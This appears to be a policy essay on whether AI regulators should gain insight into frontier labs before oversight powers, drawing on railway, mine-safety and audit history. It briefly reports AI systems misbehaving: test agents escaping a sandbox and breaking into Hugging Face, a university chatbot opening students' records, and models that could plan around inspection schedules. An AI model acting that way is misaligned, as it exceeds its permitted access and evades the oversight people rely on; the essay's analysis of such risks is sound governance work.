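# Insight before oversight in AI governance: what monitoring bodies in audit, aviation and nuclear power show

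## What insight and oversight mean, and the case for their order

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AI governance is the laws, standards and institutions that determine what such companies may do and who checks their work. Some people who work on AI policy argue that outsiders should first gain reliable knowledge of what the companies do, and that legislators should then use that knowledge to write binding rules. "Insight before oversight" is a short name for this position.

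In 2023, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposed a version of this idea. It put "regulatory visibility" first among the steps governments could take immediately, because the models were improving faster than governments could design policy for them. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, follows similar reasoning. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that the law lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence behind it and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. One purpose is to provide better evidence for later laws.

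The same question of order arose long before AI, in railways, mining, company accounting, aviation and nuclear power. Those cases can partly test the argument. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the control of frontier AI, warns that the older mechanisms suited slower technologies that stayed within one country's borders and whose risks people could describe in advance and mostly undo. An AI model might also read its inspection schedule and plan around it, which an airliner cannot do.

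### Looking without commanding

Insight means that someone outside a firm reliably knows what the firm does and how risky it is. Oversight, as used here, is the authority to make the firm act on that knowledge, through standards, licenses, penalties or stop orders.

Suppose an inspector has a legal right to enter a factory without the owner's consent. The inspector finds a cracked boiler and publishes a report that names the factory, but has no legal power to order a repair. The owner may fix the boiler out of embarrassment, or because workers who have read the report refuse to stand near it, but may also keep running it. This inspector has insight without oversight, which is roughly how Britain's first railway inspectors worked. A ministry that could close the factory but had never seen the boiler would have oversight without insight.

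Current AI proposals contain the same split. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a framework that would require developers to have every frontier model evaluated before release by CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI. Developers would not have to act on the results. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

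*Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网, relays a contrast that Julie Andersen Hill, a scholar of bank supervision, drew in remarks to CNBC between bank examiners and the evaluators whom AI companies have begun to admit. Government examiners at a large American bank can see its internal systems and question its staff. They can also tell it to drop a line of business, limit its growth or replace its managers, and in an extreme case they can close it. The AI evaluators can only investigate and report.

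### Who the monitor is, and how it learns things

A monitor is any outside person or body that examines a firm. It may be a state inspector, a private auditor, a group of peers from the same industry or a nonprofit evaluator such as METR, which assesses frontier models. Public and private monitoring can overlap. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would accept either a government agency or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects as the evaluator. Regulators also use delegation, in which a firm's own staff carry out checks on the regulator's behalf. All of these monitors are open to capture, meaning that they may drift toward the interests or outlook of the firms they watch.

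The ways of learning about a firm differ mainly in who chooses what the monitor sees. Under mandatory disclosure, the law lists the topics and the firm writes the answers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) groups AI companies' likely duties into four kinds: telling the government before a frontier training run, describing physical security and cybersecurity, reporting large data centers and large foreign cloud-computing jobs, and sharing the results of safety tests. Disclosure costs little, but its weakness is that the firm selects what to report. Anthropic's published reports on its models already run to hundreds of pages, yet Amodei has conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

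Incident reports take some of that choice away, since an event triggers the duty to report. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to its AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that this duty can reveal dangers a regulator would not have known to ask about, but notes that it all depends on how "serious incident" is defined. Such a definition can easily exclude a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, gives a small example from her work as an AI auditor. A university's chatbot, meant for questions about the academic calendar, had begun opening students' personal records, though it did nothing further with them. The engineers fixed the fault but kept no official record, and August learned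 of it only because the university had hired her to look.

In an inspection, the monitor goes to the firm's premises or into its systems and decides on the spot what to examine. An audit is narrower, because the auditor only checks the firm's own claims against evidence and states an opinion. Even a perfect audit can therefore miss a danger about which the firm made no claim. A resident inspector is stationed permanently at the site and has time to notice what a visitor would miss, including how staff behave on an ordinary day. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) raises the possibility of regulators with permanent places in AI developers' offices. The nearest existing role is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. In peer review, specialists from other firms in the industry examine a firm. They know where to look, but they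 may also expect that firm's staff to examine them later.

### What outsiders cannot see at an AI company

Before an AI company releases a model, it trains the model, saves successive versions (checkpoints), tests them and often uses them internally. Until recently, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside testers often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before its public release. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds that they mostly worked through external interfaces, sending the model inputs and reading its replies. Such tests can show what a model is able to do, but they provide little evidence of whether the company's monitoring covers every internal use of the model, or how staff respond when it detects something alarming.

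Internal use matters more as companies hand more of their own research to AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, chiefly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. That work happens before release and out of public view. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's test agents escaped a sandbox, a closed environment for experiments, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. August reports that teams inside OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks before anyone outside knew. Apollo Research argues that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. There are reasons for some of this secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company withholds some safety-relevant information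 because it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, because it is commercially sensitive.

### Four premises, and an objection to each

The case for putting insight first starts from a gap few people dispute, which is that governments know less about frontier AI than the firms that build it. The AI researcher David Krueger, in testimony on openparliament.ca, told Canadian legislators that the companies' salaries had produced a huge imbalance of talent that would take a long time to correct. The gap may be easier to narrow than this suggests, because there are so few firms to watch. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that this makes frontier development relatively legible to the law, even without a massive expansion of government capacity. The harder objection is that the firms lack the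 knowledge too. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, report leading developers' admission that they cannot fully control their systems because they do not fully understand them. Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands. Even if that succeeded completely, evaluators would know only as much as Anthropic does, which may not be enough.

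The case also assumes that a monitor can learn enough without power to command. Some evidence supports this. No statute forced Anthropic to give METR employee-like access in October 2026, and METR had already reviewed several of the company's risk reports over the preceding year. A firm may grant access to win trust or to head off stricter requirements. But a firm that grants access voluntarily also decides how much to grant. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. *Certified Safe* (2024) supplies the main objection, which is that power is itself a means of getting information. Under approval regulation, a developer cannot sell a product until a regulator certifies it, so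 the developer has a reason to present evidence that the product is safe. On this view, a monitor without authority will know less than one that has it, however generous its formal access.

Another reason to put insight first is that rules written in ignorance are expensive and hard to undo. Amodei makes this argument most fully, drawing on two older ideas. One, from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that regulators often lack the information to make complicated economic trade-offs well. The other, the Collingridge dilemma, is that people can seldom foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Amodei argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody could say exactly what form AI's risks would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore backed transparency laws in California,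 New York and Illinois, expecting the evidence they produced to guide narrower rules later.

However, Collingridge's dilemma also counts against waiting, because by the time a technology's effects are plain, it has become hard to control. Ziosi, who describes an "evidence dilemma" for AI policy, likewise treats both delay and haste as dangers. *From Principles to Rules* offers a way around the choice between them. A legislature can immediately require companies to follow a broad principle, such as reducing the risks from their systems to an acceptable level, and let regulators make the requirements more specific as they learn. If that works, limited understanding of the technology is a reason to keep early rules general but not to go without them.

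Putting insight before oversight protects people only if the knowledge gained becomes rules before serious harm occurs. Some proposals try to plan for that step. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has suggested a testing body modeled on FINRA, the private organization that polices American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. As the Council on Foreign Relations describes the plan, companies would submit models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and would become a condition of deployment in the United States once the process had proved itself. Someone would have to judge whether it had, and the companies would have an interest in the outcome.

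The slowness of legislatures counts against this premise. Amodei observes that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI can go from an amusing toy to something that rivals a nation of experts. By June 2026 he had concluded that the risks had arrived, that transparency was no longer enough, and that government should have power to block dangerous models. This could count as a success for the sequence, since evidence that models could find and exploit software flaws had changed his mind, but he feared in the same essay that the first official responses were already at least a year behind the technology. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, has called companies' voluntary reports insufficient and wants mandatory incident reporting, with power to investigate, before the next major incident. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from the evaluator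 Apollo Research, cautions that such evaluations may not achieve much if the findings carry little weight in companies' decisions.

### Supervision: information and authority together

Krueger would put oversight first. Asked how government could match the companies' technical competence, he said the first step was probably to regulate them more seriously and hold them more accountable. Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, published by the research organization GovAI, puts neither first. Wills proposes supervision, which from the start gives officials strong powers to gather information and the discretion to decide when and how to act on it. The model comes from banking, where supervisors read internal documents, interview staff at every level and require changes when they see a worrying pattern.

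For AI, the scheme would begin with a law that forbids certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Developers would then report regularly on their activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could ask for more information, sit in on internal meetings and monitor how a company used its unreleased models. At first they might do little more than share good safety practices among developers. If they later found serious risks, they could delay a deployment, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a license.

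Supervision therefore keeps part of the insight-first argument. Wills agrees that many of the gravest risks are still speculative and that rigid rules would age badly, and wants governments to build expertise before imposing them. But in a strict sequence, a monitor that finds something alarming must wait for a legislature to grant authority to act, whereas a supervisor has that authority from the first day, even if it has not used it. This reserve power can also help the supervisor learn more, because companies have a reason to be candid if they know candor can earn them lighter treatment.

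Wills concedes that discretion sits uneasily with the rule of law and can produce arbitrary decisions. Companies may not know how to comply, overzealous officials may impede useful work, and a supervisor's files would attract hackers. Capture is a particular danger where the industry pays far more than the state. The full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore reserves supervision for cases where no other form of regulation can reach the objective, the objective outweighs the risks of giving officials such latitude, and supervision could achieve it. Wills argues that frontier AI meets these conditions. The banking record gives reason for caution about the last one. Hill stresses how much power bank examiners have, but acknowledges that they failed to prevent major collapses and that critics often accused them afterwards of having grown too close to the banks.

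Supervision also faces a practical obstacle, because it needs a legislature willing to act at the outset, despite the uncertainty that leads others to recommend waiting, whereas a company can admit evaluators next week by signing a contract. *Who Can Say No?* considers such contracts useful and recommends that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers make them harder to escape by requiring supervision as a condition of doing business. Because a contract cannot bind a company that refuses to sign, the paper, like Wills, relies on statute for those cases.

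## 1830s to 1952: inspectors who could look but not give orders

Outside investigators examined steamboats, railways and coal mines in Britain and the United States long before anyone could tell the private companies that ran them what to do. The investigators gathered and published evidence, but owners remained largely free to ignore it for periods ranging from eleven to forty-nine years.

### Steamboats

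In May 1824, days after a boiler exploded aboard a steamboat in New York harbor, members of the House of Representatives discussed banning high-pressure engines from steamboats. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, the resolution died when the session was nearly over and members had almost no information about engines or boilers. That may have been lucky, because boats on the western rivers relied on high-pressure boilers, and a ban would have taken those boilers away based on little more than a guess about why boilers burst.

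Engineers disagreed about why steamboat boilers exploded. Some thought that steam pressure built up until the metal gave way, while others believed that water touching overheated plates turned into an explosive gas. In 1830 the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society of mechanics and inventors, began experiments to settle the matter, and the US Treasury paid for them. According to *Exploding Steamboats, Senate Debates, and Technical Reports*, this was the first technical investigation with federal funding. The Institute's committee had no right to board boats. Its members collected accounts of accidents, watched water boil in a small test boiler with glass windows, pumped water onto red-hot metal, and measured the strength of iron and copper at different temperatures. They found no explosive gas and showed that a gradual rise in pressure could burst a boiler violently.

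Congress was slow to use any of this. Petitions for a law had been arriving for years, and a House committee reported a bill in 1832, but nothing passed until 1838, as a document in the U.S. Congressional Serial Set records. By then exploding engines had killed more than 2,000 Americans. A Senate committee had the Institute's report, but a run of disasters probably did more to move Congress. Brockmann, a historian of the 1838 law, quotes an observer in Washington who had just heard that the steamer Pulaski had sunk after its boiler burst, apparently with only 15 survivors out of more than 200 people. "Legislation must be had on the subject," the observer wrote, "or nobody's life will be safe."

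The Act of 1838 required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months, but it set no test that a boiler had to pass. Legislators knew far more than they had in 1824 and still wrote a weak law. In 1852, after more explosions and 22 years after the experiments began, Congress finally required pressure tests, capped working pressures and had federal inspectors license engineers and pilots.

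*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a statistical study of explosions, deaths and steamboat traffic, finds that the 1852 Act sharply reduced explosions at first and that the 1838 Act did not. It also finds that boilers had been growing steadily safer, per person and mile traveled, since the beginning. Federal research and its publication may have contributed more to that improvement than federal rules did. This is the best evidence among these early cases that insight can protect people without oversight. But the Institute produced general knowledge about boilers that any builder could use, and nobody had to get a particular owner to admit that a particular boat was dangerous.

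### British railways before Armagh

Railway inspectors faced that harder task from the start. In 1840 Parliament gave the Board of Trade, the government department for commerce, its first powers to supervise railways. The first section of the Act, as printed in vLex's *Railway Regulation Act 1840*, required a company to give a month's written notice before it opened a line. Another section, in the Irish Statute Book's *Railway Regulation Act 1840*, let the Board demand returns (reported figures) from every company. A company that did not deliver them within thirty days had to forfeit money, although it faced no penalty for running dangerous trains.

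The inspectors, mostly army engineers, examined new lines, and from 1842 the Board could postpone an opening if they considered the line unsafe. This power did not extend to railways already in operation. According to the LMS Society, a group of railway historians, the Board at first could not order an accident inquiry either, although the inspectorate held one in August 1840, at Howden on the Hull and Selby line. Parliament later confirmed the inspectors' powers and their limit in the 1871 Act. Section 4, as given in the Irish Statute Book, allowed an inspector to enter any station, works or office and to summon and question anyone a railway employed. Section 3 provided that no inspector "shall exercise any powers of interference in the affairs of any company."

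After an accident, an inspector would visit the site, question drivers and signalmen, and write a report, which the Board published and sent to the company. The inspectors kept recommending three safeguards: the block system, which divides a line into sections and admits only one train to each at a time; interlocking, a mechanical link that prevents a signalman from giving a clear signal while the track is set for a different route; and continuous brakes, which the driver can apply along the whole train. In the 1870s Parliament required companies to report how far they had installed each of these. Many did install them, at least on their busier lines, but a company could still choose not to in order to save money.

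On June 12, 1889, a crowded excursion train stalled on a hill near Armagh, in the north of Ireland. The crew divided the train so that the engine could take the front half ahead. The train had a continuous brake, but of a type that stopped working once the carriages were uncoupled, and the rear half rolled back down the hill into the next train. Staff had sent that train out after a set interval, without knowing whether the line was clear. About 80 people died, many of them children.

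Before the end of August, Parliament passed the *Regulation of Railways Act 1889*, which let the Board of Trade order a company to take safety measures within a fixed time. Festipedia, a railway heritage encyclopedia, reproduces the list in its entry *Regulation of Railways Act, 1889*: the block system, interlocking and continuous brakes on passenger trains. The brakes now had to apply automatically if a train broke in two.

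Parliament could move this fast because the inspectors had already worked out what to require, and most of the industry had shown that the equipment was practical. Members did not have to guess at remedies, as the House had in 1824. The inspectors had been describing the same dangers for years and learned little new from Armagh, but the accident made Parliament willing to overrule the companies, forty-nine years after the first inspectors started work.

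### Publicity as the only sanction

Some reformers thought publicity could replace orders. Charles Francis Adams Jr. made his name with an exposé of the financiers who fought for control of the Erie Railroad. According to the encyclopedia entry *Adams Jr., Charles Francis (1835-1915)*, he came to believe that the public should control railroads through expert commissions free of party politics. He lobbied for one in Massachusetts, and when the legislature created it in 1869, the governor gave him one of its three seats, which he held for ten years.

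The commissioners had very limited powers, and their duties were so general that they had to define the job themselves. Adams chose to persuade. The commission investigated the railroads' conduct, published its findings and recommendations, and relied on public opinion to press the railroads to act on them. The historian Thomas McCraw therefore titled his account *Adams and the Sunshine Commission*.

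Railroads had some reason to heed Adams's persuasion, however. Massachusetts had reserved a right to control them when it granted their concessions, so a company that defied a reasonable recommendation ran some risk that the legislature would turn it into law. According to SNAC's archival record *Massachusetts. Board of Railroad Commissioners*, legislators did not strengthen the board's powers to adjust rates and bring about changes in equipment and service until 1911. That was forty-two years after the board's creation, and by then Congress and many other states had already given their own regulators power over rates.

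President Theodore Roosevelt applied the same idea to big business in general. He considered large companies efficient and wanted publicity to curb their unfair practices. In 1903, at his urging, Congress created the Bureau of Corporations, which could investigate most companies in interstate commerce and compel them to produce witnesses and documents, but could not order them to change how they did business. Its investigators reported to the president, who decided what to publish.

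In a statement for the Bureau's centenary, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2003) credited it with two large results. Recommendations from its 1906 report on the transport of petroleum went into that year's Hepburn Act, which tightened railroad regulation, and its study of the oil industry helped the government prosecute Standard Oil. Most inspectorates achieved less in so short a time. But both results depended on someone else's authority. Congress had to pass the Hepburn Act, and prosecutors could use the Bureau's evidence against Standard Oil because Congress had outlawed monopolization in 1890, well before it created the Bureau.

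Congress ended the arrangement in 1914, when it created the FTC and gave it power to order companies to stop unfair methods of competition. The founding statute, reproduced in Applied Antitrust's *FTC Act*, merged the Bureau into the new commission. The gap between inspecting companies and being able to give them orders had lasted eleven years, and it closed without a catastrophe. It is hard to tell how much publicity alone had changed companies' conduct, because nobody then measured its effect the way field studies did in the 2010s.

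### Coal mines: a right of entry in 1941

Congress at first gave the US Bureau of Mines even less power. The Bureau opened in 1910 to do research and investigate, according to a list of mining laws from MSHA, the federal mine safety agency. For the first 31 years, its staff had no right to enter a mine. The states handled enforcement. In 1939, members of Congress introduced a bill for federal inspection, which the United Mine Workers union backed. Mine operators, state mining officials and several governors opposed it, arguing that it would infringe on states' rights and waste money by duplicating the states' work. The bill passed the Senate in January 1940 but stalled in the House.

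Six major disasters killed 277 miners that year. Edward Wieck, a miner for twenty-five years, describes what happened to the bill next in the Russell Sage Foundation's *Preventing Fatal Explosions in Coal Mines*, which he wrote soon afterwards. He observed that "dead miners have always been the most powerful influence" on such laws. A West Virginia congressman who had fought the bill introduced a version of it himself after an explosion in his home district. While the House was debating it, members heard that four more men had died in a Pennsylvania mine, and nobody spoke against the bill.

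The 1941 Act gave federal inspectors the right to enter mines. They could examine a mine annually or whenever necessary, demand details of accidents and publish what they found. Nobody had to follow their recommendations, and state officials could apply all of them or none. The country had more than 6,000 soft-coal mines, and the Bureau obtained 107 of the 250 inspectors it thought it needed. Wieck still expected publicity to put pressure on negligent owners, and he thought federal reports would expose lax state inspectors and lead legislatures to raise their standards. But he wrote that the most important improvement would be a power to enforce.

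An early case showed that the inspectors' knowledge had limits too. They examined the Smith Mine in Montana in November 1942, and three months later an explosion there killed 74 men. Freeman and Romek (1943), in *Report on a Mine Explosion That Occurred at the Smith Mine*, defended the company they managed, so their account needs caution. They listed 31 improvements made or begun since the visit. They complained that nobody had returned to check progress and that the inspectors' full report was not mailed until March 18, almost three weeks after the explosion. They also wrote that Freeman had suggested closing the mine for a time, but the inspectors thought this unnecessary, and unwise when the war effort needed coal. The managers blamed the disaster on gas that had collected behind concrete barriers built on the inspectors' advice, but federal investigators placed the start of the explosion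 elsewhere. If Freeman did offer to close the mine, the inspectors had underestimated the danger, and a power to give orders would not have helped them.

### What inspectors had written about Centralia

The inspectors at the Centralia No. 5 mine in Illinois understood the danger very well. *The Reporter and the Mine Disaster* (Boomhower, 2018) describes how the journalist John Bartlow Martin pieced together the history from state files. The state inspector, Driscoll Scanlan, repeatedly reported that the mine was full of coal dust and could explode. His department mailed the company form letters agreeing with his findings, and the company did not reply. Federal inspectors, who first came in 1942, found the same violations and made the same recommendations, which Martin said the company also ignored.

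The main remedy was rock dusting, spreading powdered stone through a mine so that coal dust cannot carry a flame. It was expensive and slow, but well understood. In 1946 four officials of the local union wrote to the governor of Illinois, begging him "to please save our lives" by making the state enforce its mining laws. The governor later said that an investigating committee had thought the complaint made conditions sound much worse than they were.

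Federal inspectors visited the mine twice in the six months before the explosion, the second time just five days before it, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2015). John L. Lewis, president of the United Mine Workers, summarized the November report in testimony to Congress, which Past Daily's *April 3, 1947* reprints. The inspector had found excessive coal dust, no rock dusting, and so little ventilation that at one point the gauge registered no air. The company was also setting off explosives while men were underground, which state law forbade.

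On March 25, 1947, near the end of a shift, one of those charges ignited the dust. The explosion killed 111 of the 142 men in the mine, including three of the four who had signed the letter to the governor. The Bureau's investigators confirmed much of what Lewis told Congress, although he had a quarrel with the government and good reason to put the matter strongly. Their report, in the United States Mine Rescue Association's *Centralia No. 5 Mine Explosion*, describes an extremely dusty mine where the blasting broke both state law and the federal safety code. Rock dusting stopped 500 to 1,000 feet short of where the men cut coal. The explosion spread through the untreated workings and stopped when it reached the rock-dusted passages.

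State and federal officials both had authority to give orders before these men died. The head of the Illinois mining department acknowledged that state inspectors could in theory close an unsafe mine, though they normally consulted him first. The federal government had authority because it had taken control of the coal mines in 1946 during a labor dispute and was operating Centralia under a safety code. The Bureau of Mines had issued the code that July, according to Westfield (1962) in *Administration Of The Federal Coal-Mine Safety Act, 1952-61*. The secretary of the interior, Julius Krug, was responsible for both the Bureau and the seized mines. According to Lewis, Krug told senators that he had not enforced the code because the inspector had not reported "imminent danger." The federal mines administrator gave another reason in a news report held by the National Library of New Zealand,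 saying that he lacked the staff to check promptly whether mines had corrected their violations. After the explosion, Lewis said, Krug shut 518 mines as unsafe.

The power to close the mine belonged to people who had at most read about the dust, while those who had seen it could not act. Scanlan's director had not seen the inspector's first thirteen reports. Centralia is usually described as a case of missing authority, but it is at least as much a case of authority and knowledge being kept in different offices.

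### The Act of 1952

Congress responded to Centralia with a law that set the first federal safety standards but still gave inspectors no means of enforcing them. The law expired after a year. Even so, explosions killed 46 miners in 1948 and only 8 in 1949. The Bureau's circular *Coal-Mine Explosions and Coal-and-Metal-Mine Fires in the United States in 1949* attributes the low death tolls to the attention that followed the 1947 disasters, and partly to pressure from federal and state inspections. The Bureau was praising its own work, and two good years might have been luck, but the circular also describes better ventilation, rock dusting and gas checks across the industry. It seems inspectors could get results without enforcement powers while owners still remembered a catastrophe.

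The improvement did not last. On December 21, 1951, an explosion at the Orient No. 2 mine, also in Illinois, killed 119 men. According to *Final Report on Major Explosion Disaster* (Ankeny, Westfield and colleagues, 1951), the mine was reasonably well rock-dusted when federal inspectors last visited in July, although rockfalls blocked some of the escape routes. By December, coal dust had built up along the roadways, and there was too little rock dust to stop an explosion. Gas had drifted out of abandoned workings, and an electric spark ignited it.

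Congress passed the Federal Coal Mine Safety Act seven months later, eleven years after inspectors gained the right of entry and forty-two years after the Bureau opened. The first part repeated the 1941 law on entry and investigation, and the second part added enforcement (Forbes, *The Federal Coal Mine Safety Act*, 1954). Inspectors could now issue notices of violation and, where danger was imminent, order everyone out of the affected area. An operator who disobeyed such an order or refused to let an inspector in faced civil penalties (MSHA, *1952*, 2015). Inspectors could also order miners out if an operator failed to correct a less serious violation (MSHA, *Legislative History*). However, the Act exempted surface mines and any mine with fewer than 15 workers, and it imposed no fines for the safety violations themselves.

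### Whether the delay was worth it

These delays arguably produced better laws. The 1889 Act required equipment that inspectors had studied and many railways already used. The 1952 Act drew on a decade of federal inspections, and companies corrected some hazards without waiting for it. According to figures in The New York Review of Books, the death rate in American mines fell by nearly a third between 1947 and 1952, before inspectors could have used their new powers much, although starting from 1947, an unusually bad year, exaggerates the fall. The successes of an advisory inspectorate are also harder to find in the historical record than its failures, because explosions led to hearings, newspaper stories and lists of the dead, whereas improvements to ventilation after an inspector's visit were recorded briefly, if at all.

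But this argument works much better for steamboats than for coal. In 1830 engineers did not know why boilers burst, and a detailed law might have required the wrong things. In 1942 the remedies for mine explosions were already known. Wieck wrote that companies could eliminate such explosions by taking proper precautions, and officials at the Bureau of Mines estimated that existing knowledge could cut all mining deaths by 75 percent. Later inspections mostly found the same faults again. Legislators did not need the deaths at Centralia and Orient No. 2 to learn what to require.

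None of the statutes that created these inspectorates specified how much had to be known before binding rules should follow, and nobody had the job of declaring that point reached. The decision fell to legislators, who in the safety cases usually made it after a disaster. The inspectors' reports strongly influenced what the laws of 1889 and 1952 required, but had much less influence on when those laws were passed.

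## Financial audit from 1844: private examiners made compulsory by law

Public inspectors examined railways and mines, but owners could ignore them. For company accounts, legislators instead required companies to publish figures and have private examiners check them, then left the examiners largely unsupervised. The United States created an outside body to inspect these examiners sixty-nine years after the first federal securities law that required the checks.

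### Britain tries compulsion twice

In 1841 the House of Commons appointed a committee to consider a law for all incorporated companies, which Parliament had never attempted. The Joint Stock Companies Act followed in 1844 and required companies to appoint auditors. A separate Act, the *Companies Clauses Consolidation Act, 1845* (Irish Statute Book), covered railways and other companies that Parliament created one at a time. Section 101 had each company elect auditors, normally two, in the same way as it elected directors. Railways could ignore the Board of Trade's inspectors on brakes, but they had to open their books to auditors chosen by their shareholders.

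Many of these auditors were amateurs. A fellow shareholder had money at stake, and so a reason to look carefully, but might not recognize a false entry. Parliament abandoned compulsory audits in 1856. It restored them for banks in 1879, a year after the City of Glasgow Bank collapsed and investigators found that its directors had falsified the balance sheet. In 1900 it restored them for registered companies generally. A later statute, which Better Regulation's *Appointment and remuneration of auditors* reproduces, barred a company's directors and officers from auditing it. If a company did not appoint an auditor, the Board of Trade could appoint one at a member's request.

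In 1844, Parliament required companies to have audits when few people knew how to do them. During the forty-four years when audits were optional for most companies, accountants formed professional bodies and many companies hired them anyway, so trained auditors were available when the law of 1900 made audits compulsory again. That counts in favor of waiting to make audits compulsory. But in the meantime, the Glasgow bank's shareholders, who were personally liable for its debts, lost heavily because of a false balance sheet.

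### Why Congress chose private accountants

Before 1933 no general federal law required American companies to be audited, and those that were audited decided how much the accountants could examine. According to the SEC Historical Society's *The Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards*, independent accountants already audited almost every company on the New York Stock Exchange.

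Congress had passed none of the securities bills introduced since 1919, but it moved quickly after the crash of 1929 and the bank failures that followed. *The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors* (Wiesen, 1978) quotes one drafter who recalled taking a night train to Washington in April 1933 and having a bill in reasonable shape by late Saturday, with the British Companies Act as the starting point. Wiesen thinks such stories exaggerate the haste, since the drafters could also borrow from earlier bills and state laws.

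The Securities Act of 1933 required companies that offered securities to the public to register them and disclose their finances. The Federal Trade Commission administered it at first. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 extended regular reporting to companies already listed on the exchanges and created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to enforce both laws. Many states let officials decide whether an investment was good enough to sell. Congress rejected that approach, so a company could sell shares in a hopeless venture if it described the venture honestly. The binding rule was that companies had to inform investors, and in this case the same statute introduced both insight and oversight.

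Early drafts of the bill called for an audit only if a company's filing looked doubtful, and senators later considered giving the work to government employees. Colonel Arthur Carter, who ran the accounting firm Haskins & Sells and headed New York's society of certified public accountants, opposed this, telling the Senate banking committee that public accountants were better equipped for auditing than the average government agency. He replied "Our conscience" when Senator Alben Barkley asked who audited the accountants.

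Carter had a stake in the outcome. The law guaranteed his profession a market, which the American Accounting Association's *Arthur Hazelton Carter* calls an "audit franchise." But he also had a practical case. The private firms had staff and experience, their clients already paid them, and Congress had set aside no money for a corps of federal auditors. The SEC then made a similar choice about accounting standards. It had the legal authority to write them but lacked the resources, so it left most of the drafting to private bodies and intervened occasionally.

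People later disagreed about why Congress had chosen private auditors over government ones. The SEC argued that Congress expected private auditors to act as an arm of government, even to the point of reporting clients who broke the law. Others concluded that Congress must have wanted a confidential relationship in which managers would speak freely. Wiesen's study, which the accountants' professional institute published, found little in the record to settle the matter, because Congress had scarcely considered what auditors should do. Congress partly answered the question in 1995. Auditors who find a serious illegal act must now tell the SEC if the client neither deals with it nor reports it.

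The Act of 1933 also let investors sue an accountant who had certified misleading figures in a registration statement, and the accountant had to prove that the investigation had been reasonable. Two years earlier, in *Ultramares v. Touche*, New York's highest court had held that a lender could not recover money from an auditor who had negligently approved a borrower's false accounts, because the lender was not the auditor's client. William O. Douglas, a future Supreme Court justice, wrote with a colleague that the Act now measured an accountant's duty by the service to investors.

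### From a company's claim to an auditor's opinion

When a wholesaler reports $40 million of goods in its warehouses, its management is claiming that the goods exist, that the company owns them, that the list of them is complete and that they are worth $40 million. Auditors plan separate tests for each claim, because a warehouse can be full of goods that belong to somebody else or that nobody will buy.

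Auditors start by asking where a mistake or a fraud is most likely and how large it would have to be to mislead an investor. They look more closely at goods that are hard to value than at cash in a bank, and more closely at departments whose managers earn bonuses on reported profit. They also examine the company's own safeguards, such as having different employees approve and record payments, and do more testing where those safeguards are weak.

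Auditors test a company's records by comparing them with evidence. They may trace a ledger entry back to an invoice and a delivery note, watch employees count the stock, or ask a bank to confirm a balance directly to them. They usually give more weight to evidence from outside the company than to documents the company wrote. Because they cannot check every transaction at a large firm, they examine a sample and draw conclusions about the rest.

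At the end of an audit, the auditors state an opinion. According to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), an American auditor must have obtained "reasonable assurance", which is less than certainty, that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. If the auditors find a large error, they ask management to correct it. If management refuses, they can qualify their opinion or declare the accounts unreliable. Management has reason to comply because a public company needs an unqualified opinion to meet the SEC's reporting requirements. Auditors therefore have more power than the state mine inspector at Centralia, who could only repeat his warnings, because withholding a signature can put a company in breach of federal law.

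### What a sample of sixty can show

Say that 5% of a company's invoices are wrong and an auditor picks 60 of them at random. Each pick has a 95% chance of being a correct invoice, so the chance that all 60 are correct, and the auditor sees no error at all, is 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times:

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

If 5% of a company's invoices are wrong, an auditor who checks 60 at random will miss every error about 4.6% of the time. In general, if a share *p* of the records is wrong and the auditor checks *n*, the chance of missing every error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The size of the company barely matters, so 60 invoices can reveal something about a million. But random sampling is poor at finding rare faults. If one invoice in a thousand is fraudulent, a sample of 60 misses the fraud about 94% of the time, however much money is involved. Auditors therefore also deliberately check large and unusual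 items.

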